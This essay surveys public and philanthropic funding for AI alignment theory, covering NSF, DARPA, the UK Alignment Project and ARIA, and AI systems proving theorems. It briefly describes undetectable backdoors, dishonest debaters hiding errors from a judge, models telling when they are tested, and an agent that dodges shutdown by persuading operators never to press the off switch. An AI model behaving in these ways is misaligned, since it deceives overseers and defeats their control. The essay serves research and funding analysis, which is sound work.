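The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 awards, averaging about $990,000 each. Judging by its title, only Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety" is mainly theoretical. Its researchers want mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. Three other projects are meant to produce theories or guarantees for systems such as robots that learn by trial and error. The rest include tests for self-driving cars and safety methods for power grids. Between one and four of the 11 projects can therefore be counted as theory, and only Harvard's is clearly about the long-term concerns of alignment theorists.

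NSF took the programme's last applications in January 2024 and has since archived it without mentioning a renewal. That deadline passed more than a year before the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half in 2025, so federal budget cuts can't have directly caused the programme to end. Congress did not accept a cut of that size. The disruption probably matters more for new proposals. NSF also cancelled many existing grants on other subjects in 2025, so a public grant looks less secure than it once did.

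### DARPA's search for guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky research of possible military use, began a more mathematical programme in 2024. DARPA (2024) wants to test whether mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do and show when and why it will fail. The agency asked for teams led by mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians in its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), and was open to methods from fields as abstract as topology and algebraic geometry.

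The mathematical teams can work on three kinds of question:

1. How will a model do on a specific problem, given its results on similar ones?
2. How will it do on a whole class of problems, such as those that combine several skills?
3. Which design of model will do best on a given class? For example, is Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 better at logical reasoning?

Separate teams check the answers on real models. In the 18-month first phase, a prediction about a specific problem must come within 5 per cent of the test result.

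DARPA's programme overlaps with ARC's research, since both aim to predict how a system will behave on untested inputs. But DARPA's standard is too loose for rare disasters. If a system behaves well 99.99 per cent of the time, a prediction of 95 per cent would meet the standard, even though it implies 500 times as many failures. The programme is about what a system can do, while alignment theorists also worry about what it will try to do.

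Only two awards have a known size. SRI International, a research institute in California, received $1,768,725 in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build evaluation tools and test the other teams' methods. More than two thirds of the money in these two awards pays for testing, although other awards may be for mathematics.

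DARPA's newer projects leave less room for theory. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), its programme manager Matthew Marge invited American universities to propose work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, together with AI companies. Projects would get $750,000 to $3 million or more but last at most a year, too short to support a doctoral student through a thesis. Each university could send only one response, authorised by a vice-president for research or someone of similar rank, so a theorist whose colleagues already find the subject odd would first have to persuade them.

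In a smaller trial the same year, DARPA paid for engineers to test ideas from six alignment researchers, spending two weeks on each. Each researcher had to bring a hypothesis that the engineers could find some evidence for or against in that time, which rules out most of agent foundations. When the organisers advertised the trial on a forum for alignment researchers, one reader objected that making military AI more reliable would make it more dangerous. A defender replied that the armed forces would build such systems anyway, and that the trial was basic science like the work NSF supports. Theorists who share the reader's objection will not apply, even if the terms are good.

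## The British government's two programmes

Britain's public funders have been more open to alignment theory than America's. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project, which makes grants to researchers in many disciplines and countries. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is one of the project's backers. ARIA also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove that an AI system's actions are safe.

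### Questions for eleven disciplines

The Alignment Project's agenda consists of questions for eleven disciplines, which UK AISI put in rough order from the most theoretical to the most empirical. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement Demande de propositions* (2025), the French text that a Canadian research organisation published for applicants, lists them as follows:

1. Information theory and cryptography
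2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Design and evaluation of benchmarks
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation
11. Experiments on monitoring AI systems and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave

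The first five are mainly mathematical, and the sixth is partly so. Only two of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's request of the same year were mainly theoretical. The comparison is rough because one list divides the field by discipline and the other by topic, and neither sets how much money each area will get.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute finds research questions by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. It looks for steps in these arguments that nobody can yet justify and tries to restate them as problems in established fields. A computer scientist can then work on one of these problems and publish the answer without first persuading colleagues that AI might escape human control.

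For example, a safety case might depend on tests revealing a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a system misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. A secret 128-bit trigger is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so random tests will almost certainly miss it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that no efficient test can detect, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as it seems. Their strongest construction needs a network with a special algebraic structure. The agenda includes the questions of whether a backdoor can be hidden equally well in more ordinary networks and whether further training would remove it. Even a proof that detection is impossible would help, because developers would know not to rely on tests.

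The UK AI Security Institute's agenda also includes agent foundations, although Open Philanthropy had advised applicants to propose something else if they could. The institute's *Learning Theory* calls for a formal account of agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about, and it recommends work by Demski, Garrabrant and Kosoy.

One of the problems it takes from Kosoy concerns mistakes that an agent can't undo. Learning theorists measure a learner's regret, R(T), which is how far its total reward after T rounds falls short of the best possible strategy's. A good learner makes fewer and fewer mistakes, so that

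R(T) / T → 0.

Suppose a learner can earn one point a round, but a single wrong password locks it out for ever. If it gets the password wrong in round 10, it has lost about T − 10 points by round T, so its average regret approaches 1 instead of 0 as T grows. It has learned which password is wrong but can no longer use that knowledge. The usual guarantees fail in such a world, and the agenda's question is what can be proved instead when the learner's model of the world may also be wrong.

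### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Many of the questions concern debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The Alignment Project attributes this emphasis to the past work of its staff and collaborators, and also says its agenda deliberately focuses on areas that the AI safety community underrates. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the project began, had proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the advisors who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. So this funder, like Open Philanthropy, knew some areas much better than others, but here the familiar area was theoretical.

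In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one wins. The systems train by debating each other, and researchers hope they will learn to tell the truth because lies are easier to attack.

Suppose an AI system designs a power station and claims that, for any single fault, the operators will have a response that keeps the station safe. With 1,000 possible faults and 1,000 possible responses, a judge working alone might have to examine a million pairs. In a debate, a critic names the fault it thinks most dangerous, the designer names a response, and the judge examines only that pair. The critic can name a fault that has no good response if and only if the claim is false.

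The debaters can continue for more turns, with the critic naming a second fault that occurs during the response, and so on. The designer's claim then has the form

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ∃x₄ … φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

In words, for every fault x₁ there is a response x₂ such that for every further fault x₃ there is a response x₄, and so on, and at the end φ, "the station is safe", holds. With 1,000 options at each of ten turns, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, but the judge examines only one of them.

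Complexity theorists sort problems by how the effort of solving them grows with their size. An effort is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For a judge who can make only a polynomial effort, the result of 2018 can be set out like this:

| Help the judge has | Problems within reach | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can solve alone | P |
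| One advisor, who may lie | Those whose answers have a proof the judge can check | NP |
| Two debaters who both play perfectly | Those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

Most complexity theorists believe that each class is much larger than the one above it, though nobody has proved this.

The result in the last row depends heavily on the assumption that both debaters play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that the judge can't verify the answer and trusts it only because a perfect critic would have exposed a false one. Without that assumption, debate reaches only NP, the problems whose answers the judge can check.

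The debaters may also be unable to play perfectly. To be sure of the best opening move in the ten-turn debate, a system might have to search all 10³⁰ sequences. In 2023, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computation needed with a method they call doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater carries out a long computation and commits to every step, some of which may be questions that only a person can answer. The opponent points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has a million steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to that number and the judge's work is a tiny fraction of the debater's, even if the opponent has vastly more computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later essay by Brown-Cohen and Irving, connects this model to the harder problem that an opponent may know an argument is wrong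 but be unable to find the mistake.

### Errors that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows the number is not prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a factor. But it doesn't know which range contains the factor, so if it challenges one of the claims at random, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. It can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

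In this example the judge could also run the quick test, but Barnes and Christiano were worried about subjects in which the judge has no such test.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
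3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on the claim that the prover picked, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. It can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent and still doubt the argument as a whole. If it treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

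0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

To win, the prover has to pick a probability that is clearly wrong. It doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't.

However, a sound argument can be treated the same way. If an honest prover needs 1,000 steps, all essential, an estimator that is 99.9 per cent sure of each step is also only 37 per cent sure of the conclusion. The main theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. An argument is stable if it rests on enough separate pieces of evidence that its conclusion still holds when a few fail.

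But the pieces may be less separate than they look. Suppose five reports support a claim, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Five reports that all copy the same source are no more reliable than one. An AI system trying to win can produce any number of reports that only look independent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* therefore treats the independence of evidence as a separate research problem. It suggests starting with subjects such as engineering and mathematics, where people will use AI a great deal and accuracy matters. ARC's theorists face much the same difficulty when they presume independence.

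The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers every existing form of debate inadequate in at least one way, and its list of open problems shows that the theorems are far from a working method. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. UK AISI suspects this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Human judges also make systematic errors. If a judge is too easily impressed by confident language, holding more debates will not average out the error, and the debaters will learn to exploit it. The theorems also guarantee nothing about questions that have no provably right answer, which probably include many that people most want help with. UK AISI hopes someone can define honesty precisely enough to guarantee that the system at least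 gives its real best guess.

Even a complete theorem would not cover every case. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is that claims are correct in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and it holds only if training has settled into an equilibrium. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions will get about 1,000 wrong. That may be acceptable for a research assistant, but not for a system that could cause a disaster with one decision.

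### The first round of grants

The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) announced a fund of over £15 million. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reports a further contribution from Amazon of up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. This is three times what Transformer counted for Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, but less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

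UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 of the applicants to submit full proposals. It funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of all applicants and nearly 60 per cent of those shortlisted. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million.

The two stages saved unsuccessful applicants a lot of work. If a first application takes one week and a full proposal another four, the average effort was 1.5 weeks per application, since about one applicant in eight had to write both. That comes to 20 weeks for every grant won, compared with 67 if everyone had written a full proposal. For a two-year grant, 20 weeks is still 19 per cent of the time it pays for, about twice the share in the earlier example of an independent researcher whose applications succeed one time in three. A professor with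 a salary can cope with those odds better than someone living on savings.

The first application allowed about 1,200 words to cover the problem, the results, the timetable and the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave staff one week to choose the shortlist. 800 applications of that length would total nearly a million words. Reading that quickly probably favours ideas that a reviewer recognises, although a theorist who chose a problem from the agenda at least knew that the staff had already thought about it.

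Applicants on the shortlist got much more attention. Each worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped them improve the proposal, and a panel that excluded the sponsors then judged it. A similar process might have prevented some of the misunderstandings between MIRI and Open Philanthropy in 2016, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a sponsor spent half a day a week on each of the 101 applicants, the sponsors spent 202 working days on the shortlist alone.

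Other rules made the programme hard for small groups to use:

- The applicant had to be a university, a registered nonprofit or a company. A theorist working alone would have needed an organisation to apply for them.
- UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones. A grant of £450,000 over two years comes to £18,750 a month, so a group that waits a month for each payment needs about £37,500 of its own money to start. A university will hardly notice this, but a new organisation such as AFFINE might. UK AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.
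- Reviewers looked for clear objectives, "tangible outputs" and a realistic timetable. The agenda itself asks what the right formal language for agents would be, and nobody can promise to find one by a particular month.

### Which awards count as theory

UK AISI or the recipients' institutions have described eight awards, which are the clearest evidence of what the project supports. The table counts funded work as theory if its main product would be a definition, a theorem or a formal method, the same rule applied earlier to Open Philanthropy's 21 areas.

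| Project | Researchers | Theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Yes |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy (Stanford) | Yes |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Yes |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi (Stanford) and colleagues | Probably |
| Statistical foundations for post-training | Linglong Kong (Amii, a Canadian AI institute) | Probably |
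| More predictable training | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Partly |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | No |
| Whether models can tell that they are being tested | Three groups at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen | No |

Three to six of the eight awards therefore count as theory. That proportion is not a reliable estimate for all 60 awards, because universities choose which grants to publicise and UK AISI picked its three examples to show the range.

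The theoretical projects bring in people who had established careers in other subjects. Bergemann and Morris, economists who study how rules and information affect what people do, are asking, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Unlike an employee, an AI system can be built to forget a customer's secret, which may allow rules that would never work among people. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Van Roy will model in general terms how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In a second project, he, Duchi and Ramesh Johari will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. In Canada, Jin plans to use game theory to provide provable guarantees when several AI systems work together (CIFAR, 2026).

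Silverstein and Ganguli's project is harder to classify because the mathematics behind its training method is theoretical, but much of the funded work will test whether the method trains useful models at a meaningful scale. Ordinary training methods can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method that behaves like a ball rolling without friction. It never settles, but a known formula gives the probability of finding it in any region of possible solutions.

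The project has also supported ARC's work on heuristic arguments, which have their own section in the agenda. Applicants could try to prove a conjecture by Eric Neyman of ARC that, roughly, an outrageous coincidence in a circuit's behaviour always has a reason that a computer can check. They could also look for ways to estimate rare failures, and UK AISI was willing to consider algorithms too slow to use in practice.

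Neither ARC's award nor any of the eight in the table is for agent foundations. The project made about 60 awards, so these nine are too few to show that it rejected the subject. Agent foundations is on the agenda, but that doesn't show that anyone received money for it.

### Who pays, and for how long

Governments provide only part of the project's money. Its sixteen backers include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies that build or sell AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's £5.6 million is nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch, and is enough for about 12 grants of average size.

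The published figures don't show how much the British government itself contributed. If OpenAI supplied 21 per cent of the total and the other fifteen backers shared the rest equally, the effective number of funders is

N = 1 / (0.21² + 15 × 0.053²) ≈ 12.

The figure is about 1.5 if one of the other donors gave almost all the rest. It is probably well below 12, since a small foundation is unlikely to have given as much as a government. But even if the figure is low, these donors would be of a different kind from those who supported MIRI.

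A company that pays for safety research might prefer projects that don't embarrass it. OpenAI has denied influencing which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing partly supports this, since UK AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and the government announced OpenAI's contribution in February. The denial would matter more in future rounds, because the rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria.

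Canada offered up to $1 million through CIFAR for its own researchers, and Amii (2026) reports that four Canadians received awards. Although a theorem benefits every country, governments find it easier to pay for one if their own universities get the money, so the pool is less international than its list of backers suggests. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

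In the same announcement, the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and in March the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still expected one. By mid-August, its notice, *The Alignment Project*, instead described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to offer further academic grants.

UK AISI gave no reason with the notice, so any explanation is a guess. The money may have run out, because the first round appears to have used the whole £27 million. Or staff may have lacked time, because the sponsors had a great deal of work to do and Resolution's founders include researchers who left UK AISI that year. Theorists who had missed the first deadline, or had spent the summer preparing for the second, had to look elsewhere for funding.

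The change also affects the people already funded. The ELLIS Institute (2026) said its grant would pay five full-time researchers for two years. If that is typical, much of the first round's money will run out around early 2028. Two years is longer than many LTFF grants but too short for a doctorate.

The academic grants that UK AISI has promised may be smaller than the Alignment Project's. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for four challenges in AI security, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The upper limit is less than half of the Alignment Project's average grant. A grant of that size could still pay one theorist for a year or two, if the new programmes are open to mathematics.

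### Safeguarded AI

Debate leaves the final decision to a human judge. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to replace as much of that judgment as possible with proof. This requires a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act, a precise specification of what must not happen, and a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification if the model is right. A powerful but untrusted AI system could write the proof, because a short, simple program can check it line by line.

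Take a reservoir that overflows at a level of 100 units. The model is that rain and rivers add between 0 and 10 units a day. The specification is that the level never passes 100. An AI system proposes to release 10 units on any day that begins with the level above 80, and offers this proof that the level will never pass 90:

1. If a day begins at 80 or below, the level rises by at most 10, so it ends the day at 90 or below.
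2. If a day begins between 80 and 90, the system releases 10 units and at most 10 come in, so the level again ends at 90 or below.
3. The level is below 90 today, so it will stay at or below 90 on every later day.

Testing could not establish this, because tests cover only a limited number of days. The argument has the same form as Demski's tiling theorems, in which each agent passes a property on to its successor.

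The proof is only as good as the model. If a storm adds 25 units on a day that begins at 90, the level reaches 105 even after the release, and the reservoir overflows although every line of the proof is correct. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm, if the model is right).

If the proof reduces the last term to zero but engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has left out something important, they can promise only that the risk is at most 2 per cent. They can lower that figure with better hydrology or a more cautious model that allows for larger storms, but not with a better proof. With the more cautious model, the system may have to keep the reservoir emptier than anyone would like.

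This approach suits dams, power grids and factories, where engineers already have good models and can agree on what counts as failure. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that advises a minister or does scientific research, because nobody has a mathematical model of everyone who might act on the advice, or a formula for the harm it could do. Debate was designed for questions of that kind, so the two approaches have largely different weaknesses, which is a good reason for a government to support both.

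Safeguarded AI is also a more purely public source of money, because ARIA is funded by taxes and doesn't have to find partners. But the public can find out less about how ARIA makes decisions, because Parliament left the agency outside the Freedom of Information Act so that it could take risks without constant paperwork. ARIA gives its programme directors wide freedom to choose what to fund, so a theorist who persuades a director can avoid the kind of hiring committee or review panel that finds the subject strange. This also makes a programme depend heavily on one person's judgment, as MIRI's theorists depended on Soares and Yudkowsky.

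The law that created ARIA in 2022 also protects it from being abolished for ten years, but doesn't protect any particular programme. ARIA helps pay for the Alignment Project, so one round of British spending cuts could reduce both programmes. However, tax revenue depends much less on the price of AI shares than Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes do, so even modest public grants could keep some theorists employed after a crash.

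## Whether theory is underfunded or fairly judged

Theorists receive a small share of AI safety funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $1.9 million for them, while Coefficient Giving gave an estimated $400 million to AI safety as a whole. Donors may have considered theory and rightly preferred other work.

### Easy problems and long shots

John Wentworth, who studies natural abstractions, thinks funding favours problems on which it is easy to make progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she sees that she is getting nowhere, and either she changes subject or her funders drop her. Bob picks an easier problem, soon has something to show, and gets another grant.

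The field can drift this way even if nobody in it is foolish. Suppose 100 people start on each problem, and each year 80 per cent of the Bobs and 30 per cent of the Alices continue. After three years, about 51 Bobs and 3 Alices would remain, even if Alice's problem were the only one that mattered.

A critical reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is "correct prioritization by tractability", because a problem ten times as important as another is still a worse choice if progress on it is a hundred times less likely. Wentworth offers a model of how funding goes wrong but doesn't list good projects that funders refused, and he lives on grants himself. His argument also doesn't quite support funding theory in general. Bob's easy problem is debate, which takes up much of the British government's mathematical agenda, so a bigger budget for theory could go mostly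 to researchers like Bob. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks tend to see how to start on the hard problems.

Donors can also support theory without expecting it to work. Take a donor who gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a 2 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, a fifth of Paul Christiano's own estimate. If there is a 25 per cent chance that existing methods fail and the world needs a backup, the chance that ARC provides it is

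0.25 × 0.02 = 0.5 per cent.

Suppose this would cost $10 million, and that spending the same sum on mainstream methods, which already have far more money, would make a good outcome 0.1 percentage points more likely. Then the long shot would be five times as good a use of the money.

The weakness in this argument is the 2 per cent estimate, because nobody can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.02 per cent chance by reading a research agenda. At 0.02 per cent, the long shot is worth a twentieth of the mainstream grant. The same reasoning could also justify small grants to dozens of other odd ideas. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* guesses that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem, in which case small grants would achieve very little. The argument is strongest when a donor can find out early that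 a bet has failed, which Christiano thinks may well be possible with ARC but which few other theorists can offer.

### The record so far

Theory has changed little about how companies build the systems they sell. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this point against ARC in particular, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and that progress on making the systems safe will probably come the same way. The essay expresses enthusiasm for ARC's former evaluations team and doubt about heuristic arguments. Donors seem to have shared those preferences, judging by how fast the team grew after it left ARC.

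Theorists can reply that trial and error works when people can see the errors and try again. An engineer improving a translation program can read the bad translations, but can't study a failure that happens once in a billion inputs or that a system hides during tests. This is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that existing theoretical work will produce one. ARC's best result still concerns untrained networks, so the record so far favours the sceptics.

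Time pressure also supports their case. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky closed MIRI's agent foundations team largely because they doubted that such work could produce results in time, and a donor could reasonably ask why outsiders should be more hopeful. But Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about most other alignment research too, so their opinion is a reason to campaign for a pause, as they did, and gives little support to moving money from theory to experiments. Christiano has considered the same time pressure and returned to lead ARC.

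MIRI's change of mind may also have counted more than it should. One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious attempt at alignment, and thinks that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. If ten donors each lowered their opinion of theory because of what MIRI said, they were all relying on the same evidence.

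Open Philanthropy's preference for work that researchers can test regularly is harder to answer. A donor who sees results every six months has ten chances to move the money somewhere better in the five years that another donor waits for a single theory. Wentworth would say that donors who look for quick results reward Bob. ARC's contest against random sampling suggests a compromise, since it lets a donor score a theory long before anyone can use it, but a similar contest for a definition of trust is hard to imagine.

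Good proposals may also be scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its technical grants too much. But he said that when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few were excellent and ready to fund. He was describing technical work in general. Some of the shortage seems to come from how funders ask for proposals. The British government's Alignment Project later drew plenty of applications by explaining alignment in terms familiar to other disciplines, though it rejected more than nine in ten.

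### AI systems that prove theorems

A newer argument against paying theorists is that AI will soon do their mathematics, though this was still doubtful in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

That summer OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing open problems, several in fields that alignment theorists use, such as complexity theory and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. People prepared the manuscripts with help from OpenAI's model, which then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As SiliconANGLE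 (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether it matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at the time.

Epoch AI, an institute that tests AI systems, ran a more controlled trial with 68 open problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, allowed each system $300 per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent). By 29 October the total solved by anyone, using any method, had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release.

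That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, a success rate of 9 per cent. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others.

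Other claims from the same autumn are at very different stages:

- OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, has a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that it does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably is a real solution.
- OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, exists mathematically. When Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) appeared, the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it.
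- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library have certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even allowing for the unverified parts, a machine can now prove things that a theorist on a two-year grant could not. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000. A $120,000 salary would therefore pay for about 11 to 110 successes.

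### What is left for the theorists

The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal problem for a machine because everyone already agreed on what it meant. Lean's library contained a standard statement of it, so software could confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of "this system does what people intend" in any library for software to check a proof against.

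Suppose a theorist asks an AI system to design an agent and prove that the agent never stops its operators from pressing the off switch. The agent might meet this condition by persuading the operators never to press it. The proof would pass Lean's check, but the agent would still be unsafe, and someone would have to notice that the condition was the wrong one. Stuart Armstrong's indifferent machine had a similar flaw because it had no reason to keep its off switch working.

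If a theorist spends 40 per cent of her time proving things and the rest on choosing definitions and judging results, free proofs would let her do

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

times as much. If machines took over 90 per cent of the work, she could do ten times as much. In both cases a donor gets more for each salary, which is a reason to pay for more theorists. It stops being a reason only when machines can do the rest as well.

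Nobody knows how far away that is. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that after the August results, Noam Brown of OpenAI said Astra wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures". By October, several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had come up with some of its problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when asked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In machine learning research, agents have done worse. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions, partly because they responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design.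 The trial used models from the summer, and the progress in mathematics shows how quickly such a result can go out of date.

Donors seem right to wait when the work is proving a well-specified conjecture, because a machine may do in 2028, for a few thousand dollars, what they would now pay someone to spend five years on. Waiting is riskier when the work is choosing definitions. People can check a machine's proof without trusting the machine, but they have no similar check on its assessment that a definition captures what they want. Relying on that assessment would mean trusting the AI system on the point that the theory was supposed to settle. People also need years of practice to judge definitions, so there may be nobody ready to do it if donors stop paying now.

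Some theorists would lose more than others if AI took over their work. ARC wants explanations of neural networks that only an algorithm would read, so it would lose little if AI wrote them and no person understood them. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are a by-product. Agent foundations is closer to that kind of mathematics, so a proof about successors that nobody could follow would help Abram Demski much less than it would help ARC.

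If AI makes proofs easy to produce, it could also discourage people from publishing good questions. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. Alignment benefits when strangers solve a problem overnight, but a young theorist who needed the publication loses out, so donors who want good questions may have to pay for them directly rather than wait for a paper.

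### Ten funders with the same reviewers

The objection to relying on a few donors is that they make the same mistakes. Lewars (2026) writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He wants large rival funders who can decide close cases differently. Coefficient Giving agrees at least in part. It has told other donors that many of its top grantees want less than half their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more.

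How much would more funders help? Suppose a single funder refuses 70 per cent of the good proposals in theory, because they are so hard to judge. Replace it with ten equal funders, any one of which could pay for the project. If each judges independently and is just as fallible, the chance that all ten refuse a good proposal is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

If all ten ask the same reviewers and do what they advise, it is still 70 per cent. In between, suppose the funders follow the shared advice on a fraction c of proposals and decide separately on the others. With n funders, each of which refuses with probability q, the chance that all refuse is

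c × q + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

The table also shows what happens to worthless proposals, of which each funder accepts 5 per cent by mistake.

| | Good proposals that nobody funds | Worthless proposals that someone funds |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 70% | 5% |
| Ten funders, same reviewers | 70% | 5% |
| Ten funders, shared advice on half of proposals | 36% | 23% |
| Ten independent funders | 3% | 40% |

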